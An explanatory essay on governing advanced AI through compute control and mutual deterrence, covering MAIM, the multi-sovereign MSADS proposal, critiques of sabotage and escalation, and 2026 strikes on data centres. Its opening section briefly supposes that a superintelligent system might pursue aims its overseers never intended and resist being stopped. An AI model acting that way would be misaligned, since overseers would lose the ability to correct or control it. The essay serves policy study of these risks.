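# Joint deterrence and control of computing power as a route to AI governance, and Europe's possible role

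## Why would states try to deter AI development and control computing power?

Joint deterrence and control of computing power is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI). Several states would jointly supervise the hardware behind the most powerful AI systems and threaten to disable any project that evaded supervision. No such arrangement exists. The most explicit plan for one, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), comes from a 2026 forum report, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*. The proposal combines two older approaches. Governments already restrict the sale of AI chips, and since the late 1940s strategists have studied how one country can deter another with threats. Supporters of combining them fear that AI could make one country's lead dangerous to every other country, and they doubt that countries would keep a signed promise to slow down.

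### Compute, training and inference

In AI, "compute" means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, along with the data centres that house those chips. A modern model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text or images through the network while software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example when the chips use its weights to compute an answer to a user's question.

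Training a model takes far more hardware than running a single copy of it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that became the standard AI processor. Only a few GPUs can then run a copy. Inference, or running trained models, still takes most of the compute when millions of people use them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90 percent of its workload. But a government that wants to stop a particular dangerous model has to worry about even a single copy. Training that model requires an industrial site full of chips, but the trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. For the top open models, Barnett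 puts the file's size at about one terabyte.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the machine. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that rules can use either. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. It required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and single-site clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running constantly at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the training-run limit in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or a little under twelve days.

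Regulators measure the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model because it roughly tracks the model's ability. The relation follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's prediction error by about the same fraction. Sastry and colleagues caution that the law is better for forecasting prediction error than any particular skill, and that better algorithms change how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Developers still rely on the relation, and the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to the early 2020s.

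### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to take back once published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties that follow from this.

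Compute is detectable because the big AI clusters of early 2024 held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, in buildings that could cost several billion dollars. Only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, Nvidia designed over 90 percent of data-centre GPUs, and one Dutch firm, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC relies on. Those market shares are several years old, but in August 2026 Barnett still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

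Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

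The ratings are judgements, and several are debatable. But the contrast between the first and last columns is hard to dispute, and it is why most proposals target hardware and the training stage.

States already use control of computing power against each other. On 7 October 2022, the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and much of the equipment for making them. A regime shared by rivals would be much harder technically, because it would need chips that meter their own use and can prove what they computed without revealing secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that no such mechanisms yet meet the standard governance would require.

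### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means persuading people not to act by changing what they expect to happen if they do. It can work by punishment, which threatens a penalty afterwards, or by denial, which makes the act look likely to fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a parked car. A thief who sees a camera, a theft-prevention device and no valuables inside will look for an easier target. The prospect of prison deters the thief by punishment.

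Nuclear strategy includes both deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea deters by punishment, because it can destroy an attacker's cities even after suffering a first strike. A missile shield good enough to stop most incoming warheads would deter by denial, because the attacker would expect the strike to achieve little.

A state can try to deter a rival from pursuing an AI project by threatening to wreck the rival's data centre before the project succeeds, which is mostly denial, or by threatening to damage its wider economy for trying, which is punishment. The best-known version of AI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so no state makes one.

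Threats deter some states better than others. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country from attack, and studied four historical episodes in depth. The aggressor's motivation mattered most. Weakly motivated aggressors were easy to deter, while intensely motivated ones, whose sense of threat came close to paranoia, could be impossible to deter. The second most important factor was how clearly the defender stated what it would not tolerate. The study also found that aggression came more often from desperation than from opportunism, and that leaving an adversary no way out tended to backfire. These findings concern military attacks on countries, so they apply to data centres only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a government that believes its survival depends on AI would be so strongly motivated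 that it might be impossible to deter.

### What the proposals are meant to prevent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers define these terms differently. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate the subject in the five papers of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and one contributor, the strategist Karl Mueller, defines AGI as including the ability to improve itself. Much of the alarm rests on that ability. If AI can do AI research, each generation of systems helps to build a better one, and the gap between AGI and superintelligence might close quickly, in what is usually called an intelligence explosion.

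States may fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they can no longer resist it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports one forecast of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The first country to make such progress might learn to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Its rivals would then lose the ability to retaliate, which has protected them since the Cold War.

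The winner might also be unable to control what it had built. An AI system more capable than its overseers might pursue aims they never intended, and they might be unable to stop it. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* reports that between 38 and 51 percent of surveyed AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from advanced AI at 10 percent or more. Racing increases the risk because safety work takes time. Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that commercial rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners.

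A state might also start a war to prevent either outcome. Mueller calls this preventive attack, in which a state tries to halt a rival's real or imagined progress by means ranging from quiet sabotage and cyberattack to assassination and missile strikes. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability, unlike planes and missiles, is hard to count. Two governments can therefore look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and either might decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

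### The sceptical case

Some doubt that any of this is near. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI sooner, giving it even odds by 2033 as of February 2026. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought economies and armed forces would need more than a few further years to absorb it. A slow arrival would give rivals time to copy, adapt or negotiate.

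James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, disputes a different step in the argument. He thinks that even if AGI arrives, it would not let its owner conquer or bully a nuclear-armed state, because that state needs only to keep the ability to destroy some of the attacker's cities. A disarming first strike would have to succeed at an enormous number of points, on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. The defender can use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose among plans by flipping a coin, which no intelligence can predict without information it lacks. If the attacker's missile defences became too good, the defender could smuggle a bomb in. Brilliant weapon designs would also have to get through factories, budgets and military bureaucracies before they changed anything. Fearon worries more about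 terrorists with engineered pathogens, and about propaganda.

This is a good argument against panic over conquest, but it has limits. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so his argument does not address the fear of losing control of AI. It applies to states with nuclear weapons, and most states have none. It also does not settle how leaders would behave because, as Mueller stresses, they act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not the belief is true. Even the MSADS report agrees with much of the argument. It too considers a nuclear deterrent far easier to maintain than to erode, and it expects a state such as the United States to need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. It disagrees with Fearon about what frightened governments might do in those years.

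### Why 2026, and why Europe

Political and business leaders now talk about AI as a contest between states. In an essay of 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In remarks that the *New York Times* reported on 14 September, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both men, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, such talk from American leaders could help to start a race between the two countries.

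The US government's decision in 2026 to block access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, mattered more to countries outside the two leading powers. It drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch" over a technology others had come to depend on. The European Union's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, warns that without compute, models and data infrastructure, Europe will remain "a vulnerable user of frontier AI systems".

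That is the position of a middle power, meaning here a state with real influence that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that only those two countries can come close to controlling the whole AI production chain. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) judge that Sweden, on its current path, will probably be unable to sustain frontier development alone, and they propose that mid-sized economies pool their resources to build frontier models.

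Pooling would give such countries a stake in the technology, but it would not by itself let them stop somebody else's dangerous project. For that, MSADS would combine deterrence with control of computing power, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A state cannot credibly threaten an AI project that it cannot find, and the chips are the easiest part to find. Supervising chips is not enough on its own, because a determined government can expel the inspectors and carry on, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

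Under the proposal, France, the United Kingdom and the EU would take the first steps. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, the Netherlands has ASML, and European governments are on less hostile terms with Washington and Beijing than those two are with each other. European states also have more to gain from a shared regime than a country that expects to win the race. This gives them a motive to propose one, but it also gives suspicious American or Chinese officials a reason to examine the terms closely.

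## How would mutual deterrence over AI work, and would it hold?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, set out the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a government which sees a rival closing in on superintelligence has no reason to trust the rival's promises about how it will use the technology, and would rather threaten to wreck the project while it still can. If every leading state can make that threat and knows that the others can too, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance without interference.

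### A prediction and a recommendation

The paper makes a prediction and a recommendation, which readers have often confused. The prediction is that states already face mutual deterrence over AI, or soon will, with or without an agreement. The recommendation is that governments should accept this situation and make it more stable. A reader could accept the prediction and still want the United States to escape mutual deterrence.

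*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) bases the prediction on how vulnerable AI projects are. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down relative to its competitors.

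The threatened response comes in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. It starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a personal opinion essay by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating gradually. A mild step gives the target a chance to back down, and the attacker may not know whether a mild step is enough until it has tried one.

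The proposal includes measures to make this less dangerous. Governments would declare in advance how they would escalate, and tie each step to a stated security interest. They would discuss which projects they could not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways a rival might see as preparation for a race. They would also accept inspections, partly to prevent attacks on data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja think a minimal version needs no treaty, though a more stable one would need verification and enforcement. They hope deterrence would hold for some years, until states could move to a more durable arrangement.

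Several of these measures keep a country's AI projects easy to observe and attack. Few governments would accept that unless they already believed the prediction, and the record so far gives them little reason to. Abecassis asked in 2025 why, beyond export controls, no one had yet seen states threaten or sabotage one another's AI work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but their answer makes MAIM a forecast of what governments will come to believe, which is much harder to check than the exposure of data centres.

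### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quantified the forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, although he notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete. He breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a credence, his personal probability that it is true. The right-hand column below shows what the overall estimate would be if that claim were certain and his other credences were unchanged.

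| Claim | Delaney's credence | Overall estimate if the claim were certain |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone builds superintelligence | about 70% | 36% |
| Given that fear, China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% | 42% |
| Given the fear and the attacks, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | 42% |

The overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about one in four. Small changes in confidence matter because they compound. The result would be 51 percent if every claim were given 80 percent, and 12.5 percent if each were given 50 percent.

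Delaney is most confident about China's fear, because he expects Beijing to watch American progress closely. But he doubts it in two respects: influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and accurate spying on a project does not reveal what the finished technology would do. China might also expect to keep up. In an earlier essay with Peter Wildeford, Delaney observed that China had trailed the United States by only about six months and could probably steal a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could become an enormous gap once AI systems do AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion.

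Whether China would attack depends heavily on what it expects the United States to do with total superiority. Delaney finds it hard to see how Washington could bind itself not to use it. But a superior United States might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources and might put American cities at risk. On whether the United States would back down, he thinks the American public would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. But its leaders might find submission humiliating, or think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing.

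Delaney multiplies the figures, "taking these three premises as largely independent". He does not need independence, because he states each claim on the condition that the earlier ones hold, and such conditional probabilities multiply exactly. It is unclear whether 60 percent is his figure for an American retreat *after* Chinese attacks or a general impression of American resolve. He acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce escalation, so the probabilities of an attack and a retreat are linked.

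The link between China attacking and America backing down can change the estimate a lot. Suppose China is 80 percent likely to attack an America that would back down and 30 percent likely to attack one that would not. If there is a 60 percent chance that America would back down, China's overall chance of attacking is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 percent, the same as Delaney's figure. But the chance of an attack followed by a retreat is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent, compared with 36 percent from multiplying the two 60 percent chances, and the overall estimate rises from 25 to 34 percent. The link could also lower the estimate, if the same evidence that frightened Beijing persuaded Washington that the prize was worth a war. Two events that each have a 60 percent chance can occur together anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of the time, so Delaney's figures are compatible with an overall estimate anywhere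 from 14 to 42 percent.

Read literally, Delaney's estimate counts MAIM as successful only if attacks cause a delay. This leaves out what would be MAIM's greatest success, a threat so convincing that the United States never raced and no attack was needed. The estimate also counts a six-month delay as success, which is a modest gain for risking a war between nuclear powers.

He assesses the recommendation separately by comparing three outcomes. MAIM might escalate into nuclear war. It might produce a long joint slowdown, whose value depends on whether researchers use the time to make AI safe and on how good a future shared with China would be. Or China might do nothing while the United States races ahead alone, with less time for safety work. People who weigh these outcomes differently want opposite policies. Some want remote, lightly protected data centres, while others want hardened ones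 backed by threats of severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to fund verification research, because an agreement would need it and a government loses little by having it.

### Observing a rival's progress

A state can stop a project in time only if it can see how far the project has come. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could reliably see this. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he points out that spies can count chips and data centres most easily, but better algorithms can substitute for hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, for considerably less money and with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

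Arnold also worries that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and in many places at once, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote. He adds that spying could itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal the means of reaching it.

He says American analysts could make two mistakes. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that really was one. A frightened government will not weigh these errors equally. If missing a real breakthrough would do nine times as much harm as a needless attack, attacking has the lower expected harm once the chance of a real breakthrough passes 10 percent. Each side can work out that the other faces this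 calculation, which gives both a reason to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they don't blame MAIM for it. They argue that any race towards superintelligence between states that distrust each other would have the same problem, and that MAIM at least adds inspections and regular talks. They also think states would have time to act, because most projections put months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence.

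The point about blame is fair, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. Abecassis argues that the plan is circular: a state is supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, yet it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Ordinary espionage could partly solve this problem, since large data centres are hard to hide. It would be much less help in telling whether the computers inside were answering customers' questions or being used to have AI develop more advanced AI.

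### Drawing a red line

A red line is the act that triggers the response. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at the point where thousands of AI systems conduct AI research with full autonomy. Abecassis objects that this line is about as late as it could be, leaving rivals little room for error before they lose the ability to respond. AI already helps human researchers, and its share of the work grows smoothly, so there may be no particular day when a rival can declare that the line has been crossed.

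Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, after the tactic of taking something in steps too small to provoke a fight. Moving the line earlier, to the skills that would make autonomous research possible, creates other problems. Companies train general models, and one that is unusually good at programming is probably also useful for AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's skills before training, and they can add to them afterwards. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

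Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival appears willing to test the limit. Laws also restrain people despite relying on imprecise words like "reasonable". If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney similarly notes that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

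These examples show that vague threats can deter, but they concern events that both sides recognise when they happen, such as a blackout or an aircraft over the border, even if they disagree about how serious the event is. Gradual automation of research is not evident in the same way. Mazarr and colleagues' finding that clearly stated limits help to deter aggressors also counts against relying on deliberate ambiguity.

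Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders could check these far more easily, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the danger. The multi-sovereign plan takes a similar approach by putting most frontier compute under joint control.

### Would sabotage stop a project or slow it?

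Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for the American research organisation RAND, argued that a state threatened with attack has little incentive to halt its AI programme. Halting means losing the programme, which is the same loss a successful attack would cause, while continuing gives the state a chance of keeping it.

When the prize is enormous, a threat to sabotage the project deters a government only if the sabotage is nearly certain to succeed. Otherwise, the threatening state must add punishment. Suppose, using invented values, that a government values superintelligence at 100 units and the project costs 5. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the expected return from racing is (1 − *s*) × 100 − 5, which stays positive until *s* reaches 95 percent. If racing also brought a punishment worth 45 units, whatever happened to the project, the threshold would fall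 to 50 percent.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be anywhere near certain to work. Developers who lose a training run can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. In the war games he has taken part in, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. He also acknowledges, in MAIM's favour, that cautious leaders might give up at a much lower risk of failure than the calculation implies, to avoid losing a huge investment.

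Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays a rival's AI project, MAIM would have to rely on attacks on a wider range of targets. It would then shift from deterrence by denial, which scholars usually consider more stable, to deterrence by punishment, which carries more risk of uncontrolled war.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Preparing for attack takes money and people away from research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could steer a developer towards safer ones. And a state that fortifies its project, refuses inspections and ignores repeated warnings has shown its intentions, so others could then consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They doubt that any government would press on despite all this. Most of these benefits, though, amount to slowing a rival and learning about it. They could justify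 sabotage without showing that malfunction is assured, as MAIM's name implies.

### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

An attack on a data centre might start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be a greater provocation. The United States could try to deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation and hardening its sites, and China's leaders might then decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

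Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage in these circumstances as self-defence, because they see the state pursuing total dominance as the aggressor. They argue that governments would feel pressure to attack that state even if MAIM had never been proposed. A declared escalation ladder would at least let them start with milder measures.

MAIM's proponents cite America's nuclear warning about cyberattacks as their best example of how vague threats can succeed, but it also weakens their case. If that warning deters attacks on American infrastructure, it presumably deters attacks on American data centres too, so the more effective it is, the less likely China is to carry out its side of MAIM. A government might still attack if it thought its survival was at stake, but there is little history to show how leaders choose when both attacking and holding back could mean losing everything.

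Wildeford and Delaney's broader objection is that MAIM draws credibility from nuclear deterrence without meeting the conditions that made it work. They list seven: a nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, enough weapons survive to retaliate, the retaliation is very likely to hit its target, the weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that AI lacks the clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they regard the other three conditions as uncertain.

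Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, or acting before a rival finishes its AI project. A pre-emptive attacker needs no surviving reserve of weapons, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme are a better comparison.

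This means the conditions about attribution and surviving weapons no longer apply. A state planning to pre-empt still has to recognise the trigger, detect the project and expect the attack to succeed. Its rival also has to understand the danger, or it will not hold back. The comparison with Iran understates the risk to the attacker, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and China has hundreds.

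### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Until recently, there was little experience to show how a data centre, its owner or its government would cope with a military attack. On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the giant companies that rent out computing worldwide (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

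According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. The disruption stayed local because cloud companies spread their services over many sites.

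The sites themselves recovered poorly. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported at the end of April that Amazon expected repairs to take several months. On 21 July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) found no independent confirmation. In mid-September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on repairing some of the damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of the three Emirati groups. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

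It is hard to tell how governments responded to the loss of the data centres in particular, because the war was already under way. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end it, but they were exchanging fire again in July. The Emirati reaction is clearer, with officials considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid this kind of hardening, and an actual attack prompted it. The strikes also hit two countries that were hosting an American company's machines, which sets an awkward precedent for any middle power that hopes to attract foreign compute.

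The war in Ukraine provides a more direct case of retaliation. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one in twenty customers was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reports this in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian translation of his *Scientific American* article.

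In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres. One attack hit a site at Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Drones also knocked out parts of a 63-megawatt campus at Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* calls the country's largest.

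The Yandex strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. They came closer to an attack on AI than the other strikes, because the sites housed three supercomputers built with Nvidia's A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* adds that Ukraine later hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. It is still uncertain how much these strikes will set back Russian AI.

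These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about vulnerability. Drones disabled large commercial sites for months, and guards and fences designed to stop intruders did not protect them. The attacks also support Abecassis's argument about delay, because companies with spare capacity abroad restored most services quickly. A frontier training run might be harder to move than a website, because few places have enough of the right chips, but its developer could still keep copies of the unfinished model elsewhere.

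These strikes are weak evidence of whether China would attack an American data centre in peacetime, because nobody carried them out to stop a superintelligence project and the countries involved were already fighting. They may have made the idea less shocking, though. Delaney gave the novelty of physical attacks on civilian AI projects as one reason to doubt that China would start them, and thought they would seem less outlandish if war had already broken out over Taiwan. Doug Madory, an internet analyst whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, expects people to remember 2026 as the first year in which drone strikes on data centres became commonplace.

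### Resilience, or pressure towards a shared gain

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND propose reducing the fear that drives states to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making the AI ecosystem more resilient, inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that knows it can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches conflict with MAIM's advice to keep AI projects vulnerable. They suit a world where AI gives the leading country a manageable advantage. If that country could disarm everyone else, a lagging rival could not ride out its advantage, and a resilient American programme would only make the rival more desperate.

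Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, would keep the pressure but use it to push a rival into an arrangement that benefits both states. In *Coercive Cooperation* he distinguishes this from ordinary coercion, in which one state extracts a concession from another. He illustrates the opportunity with a table of payoffs, in which each pair gives the result for state A and then for state B.

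| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks defensive stability** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

If both states seek domination, each risks ruin for a chance at triumph. Drexler expects advanced AI to produce enough wealth for all, so two states that settled for defence would each get nearly everything that victory would have brought. He thinks states end up gambling because they do not believe a secure defence is possible. They keep doing so because they do not know about the better option, their military institutions are organised around winning, and they fear that the other side will cheat.

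Drexler's own numbers show a small incentive to cheat. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating, so cooperation does not sustain itself. But suppose B detects cheating with probability *q*, and detection returns both states to the arms race, with an average payoff of zero. Cheating is then worth (1 − *q*) × 100, which is less than 95 whenever *q* exceeds 5 percent, so even mediocre inspections would be enough. Drexler concedes in a note that his figures may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy. If leaders valued victory at 150, inspectors would need to catch more than about 37 percent of cheats.

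To put pressure on the other side, Drexler relies on a distinction the economist Thomas Schelling drew between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise that, if the other side disobeys, the speaker will do something they would rather not do, so the other side may doubt it. A warning describes what will happen anyway, because the speaker would have every reason to do it. "If you invade us, we will fight" is a warning. Drexler prefers warnings about the dangers of an unrestrained arms race because they are easier to believe and less insulting, and because some officials on the other side will already agree with them.

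By this distinction, MAIM depends heavily on how much China fears American superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expected it to end their rule, and thought an attack would prevent it, announcing the attack would be a warning. If they doubted either point, the announcement would be a threat, and Washington might go ahead on the assumption that China would not attack. Delaney sees room for a bargain in the first case, since a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American restraint.

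Drexler's route has a timing problem, because the defensive systems and inspection methods he has in mind depend on AI far more capable than today's, while MAIM exists to keep states from rushing to build it. He wants to redirect the competition and doubts the value of trying to stop it, so his proposal offers less to people who fear losing control of the AI itself. Pressure for mutual benefit also looks much like ordinary bullying to the state being pressured. China would have little reason to believe an American offer that left American laboratories free to carry on, and the United States would have just as little reason to believe a similar Chinese offer. A persuasive offer would have to restrict the state making it, under rules that its rival could check and help to enforce.

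## What is the multi-sovereign proposal?

The multi-sovereign proposal, MSADS, would place the same restrictions on every country that joined. Members would put most of their frontier compute under an international body, and a large enough group of members could switch that compute off.

The forum text is one person's 16-page summary of a longer report he was still finishing, and he invites objections. At the end of an appendix on pressing reluctant countries to join, he writes that he is still "uncertain whether this overall approach is net positive". His doubt may concern the pressure more than the institution, since he wants willing governments to start preparing for the institution immediately.

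MSADS builds on MAIM by adding a shared institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), which would supervise the shared facilities. Under Multi-Sovereign MAIM (MS-MAIM), both the IOCCR and its member states would have the power to halt dangerous AI work. To get countries to join, the proposal would use the kind of pressure towards a shared gain that Drexler describes in *Coercive Cooperation*.

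### Why equal AI would not be enough

The MSADS paper argues that much of the danger would remain even if MAIM kept every state from pulling far ahead in AI. Suppose the United States and China had equally capable AI and neither could secretly improve its own. Each would still have to decide how much of its economy and government to hand over to AI, and the one that handed over more would probably grow faster.

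Part of the pressure is economic, because a country that makes its AI systems wait for human approval falls behind one that does not. The rest is military, because a government could quickly redirect AI systems and robots from civilian production to weapons, whereas human workers need retraining for new jobs. A rival would therefore have reason to fear even peaceful industrial growth, and to match it.

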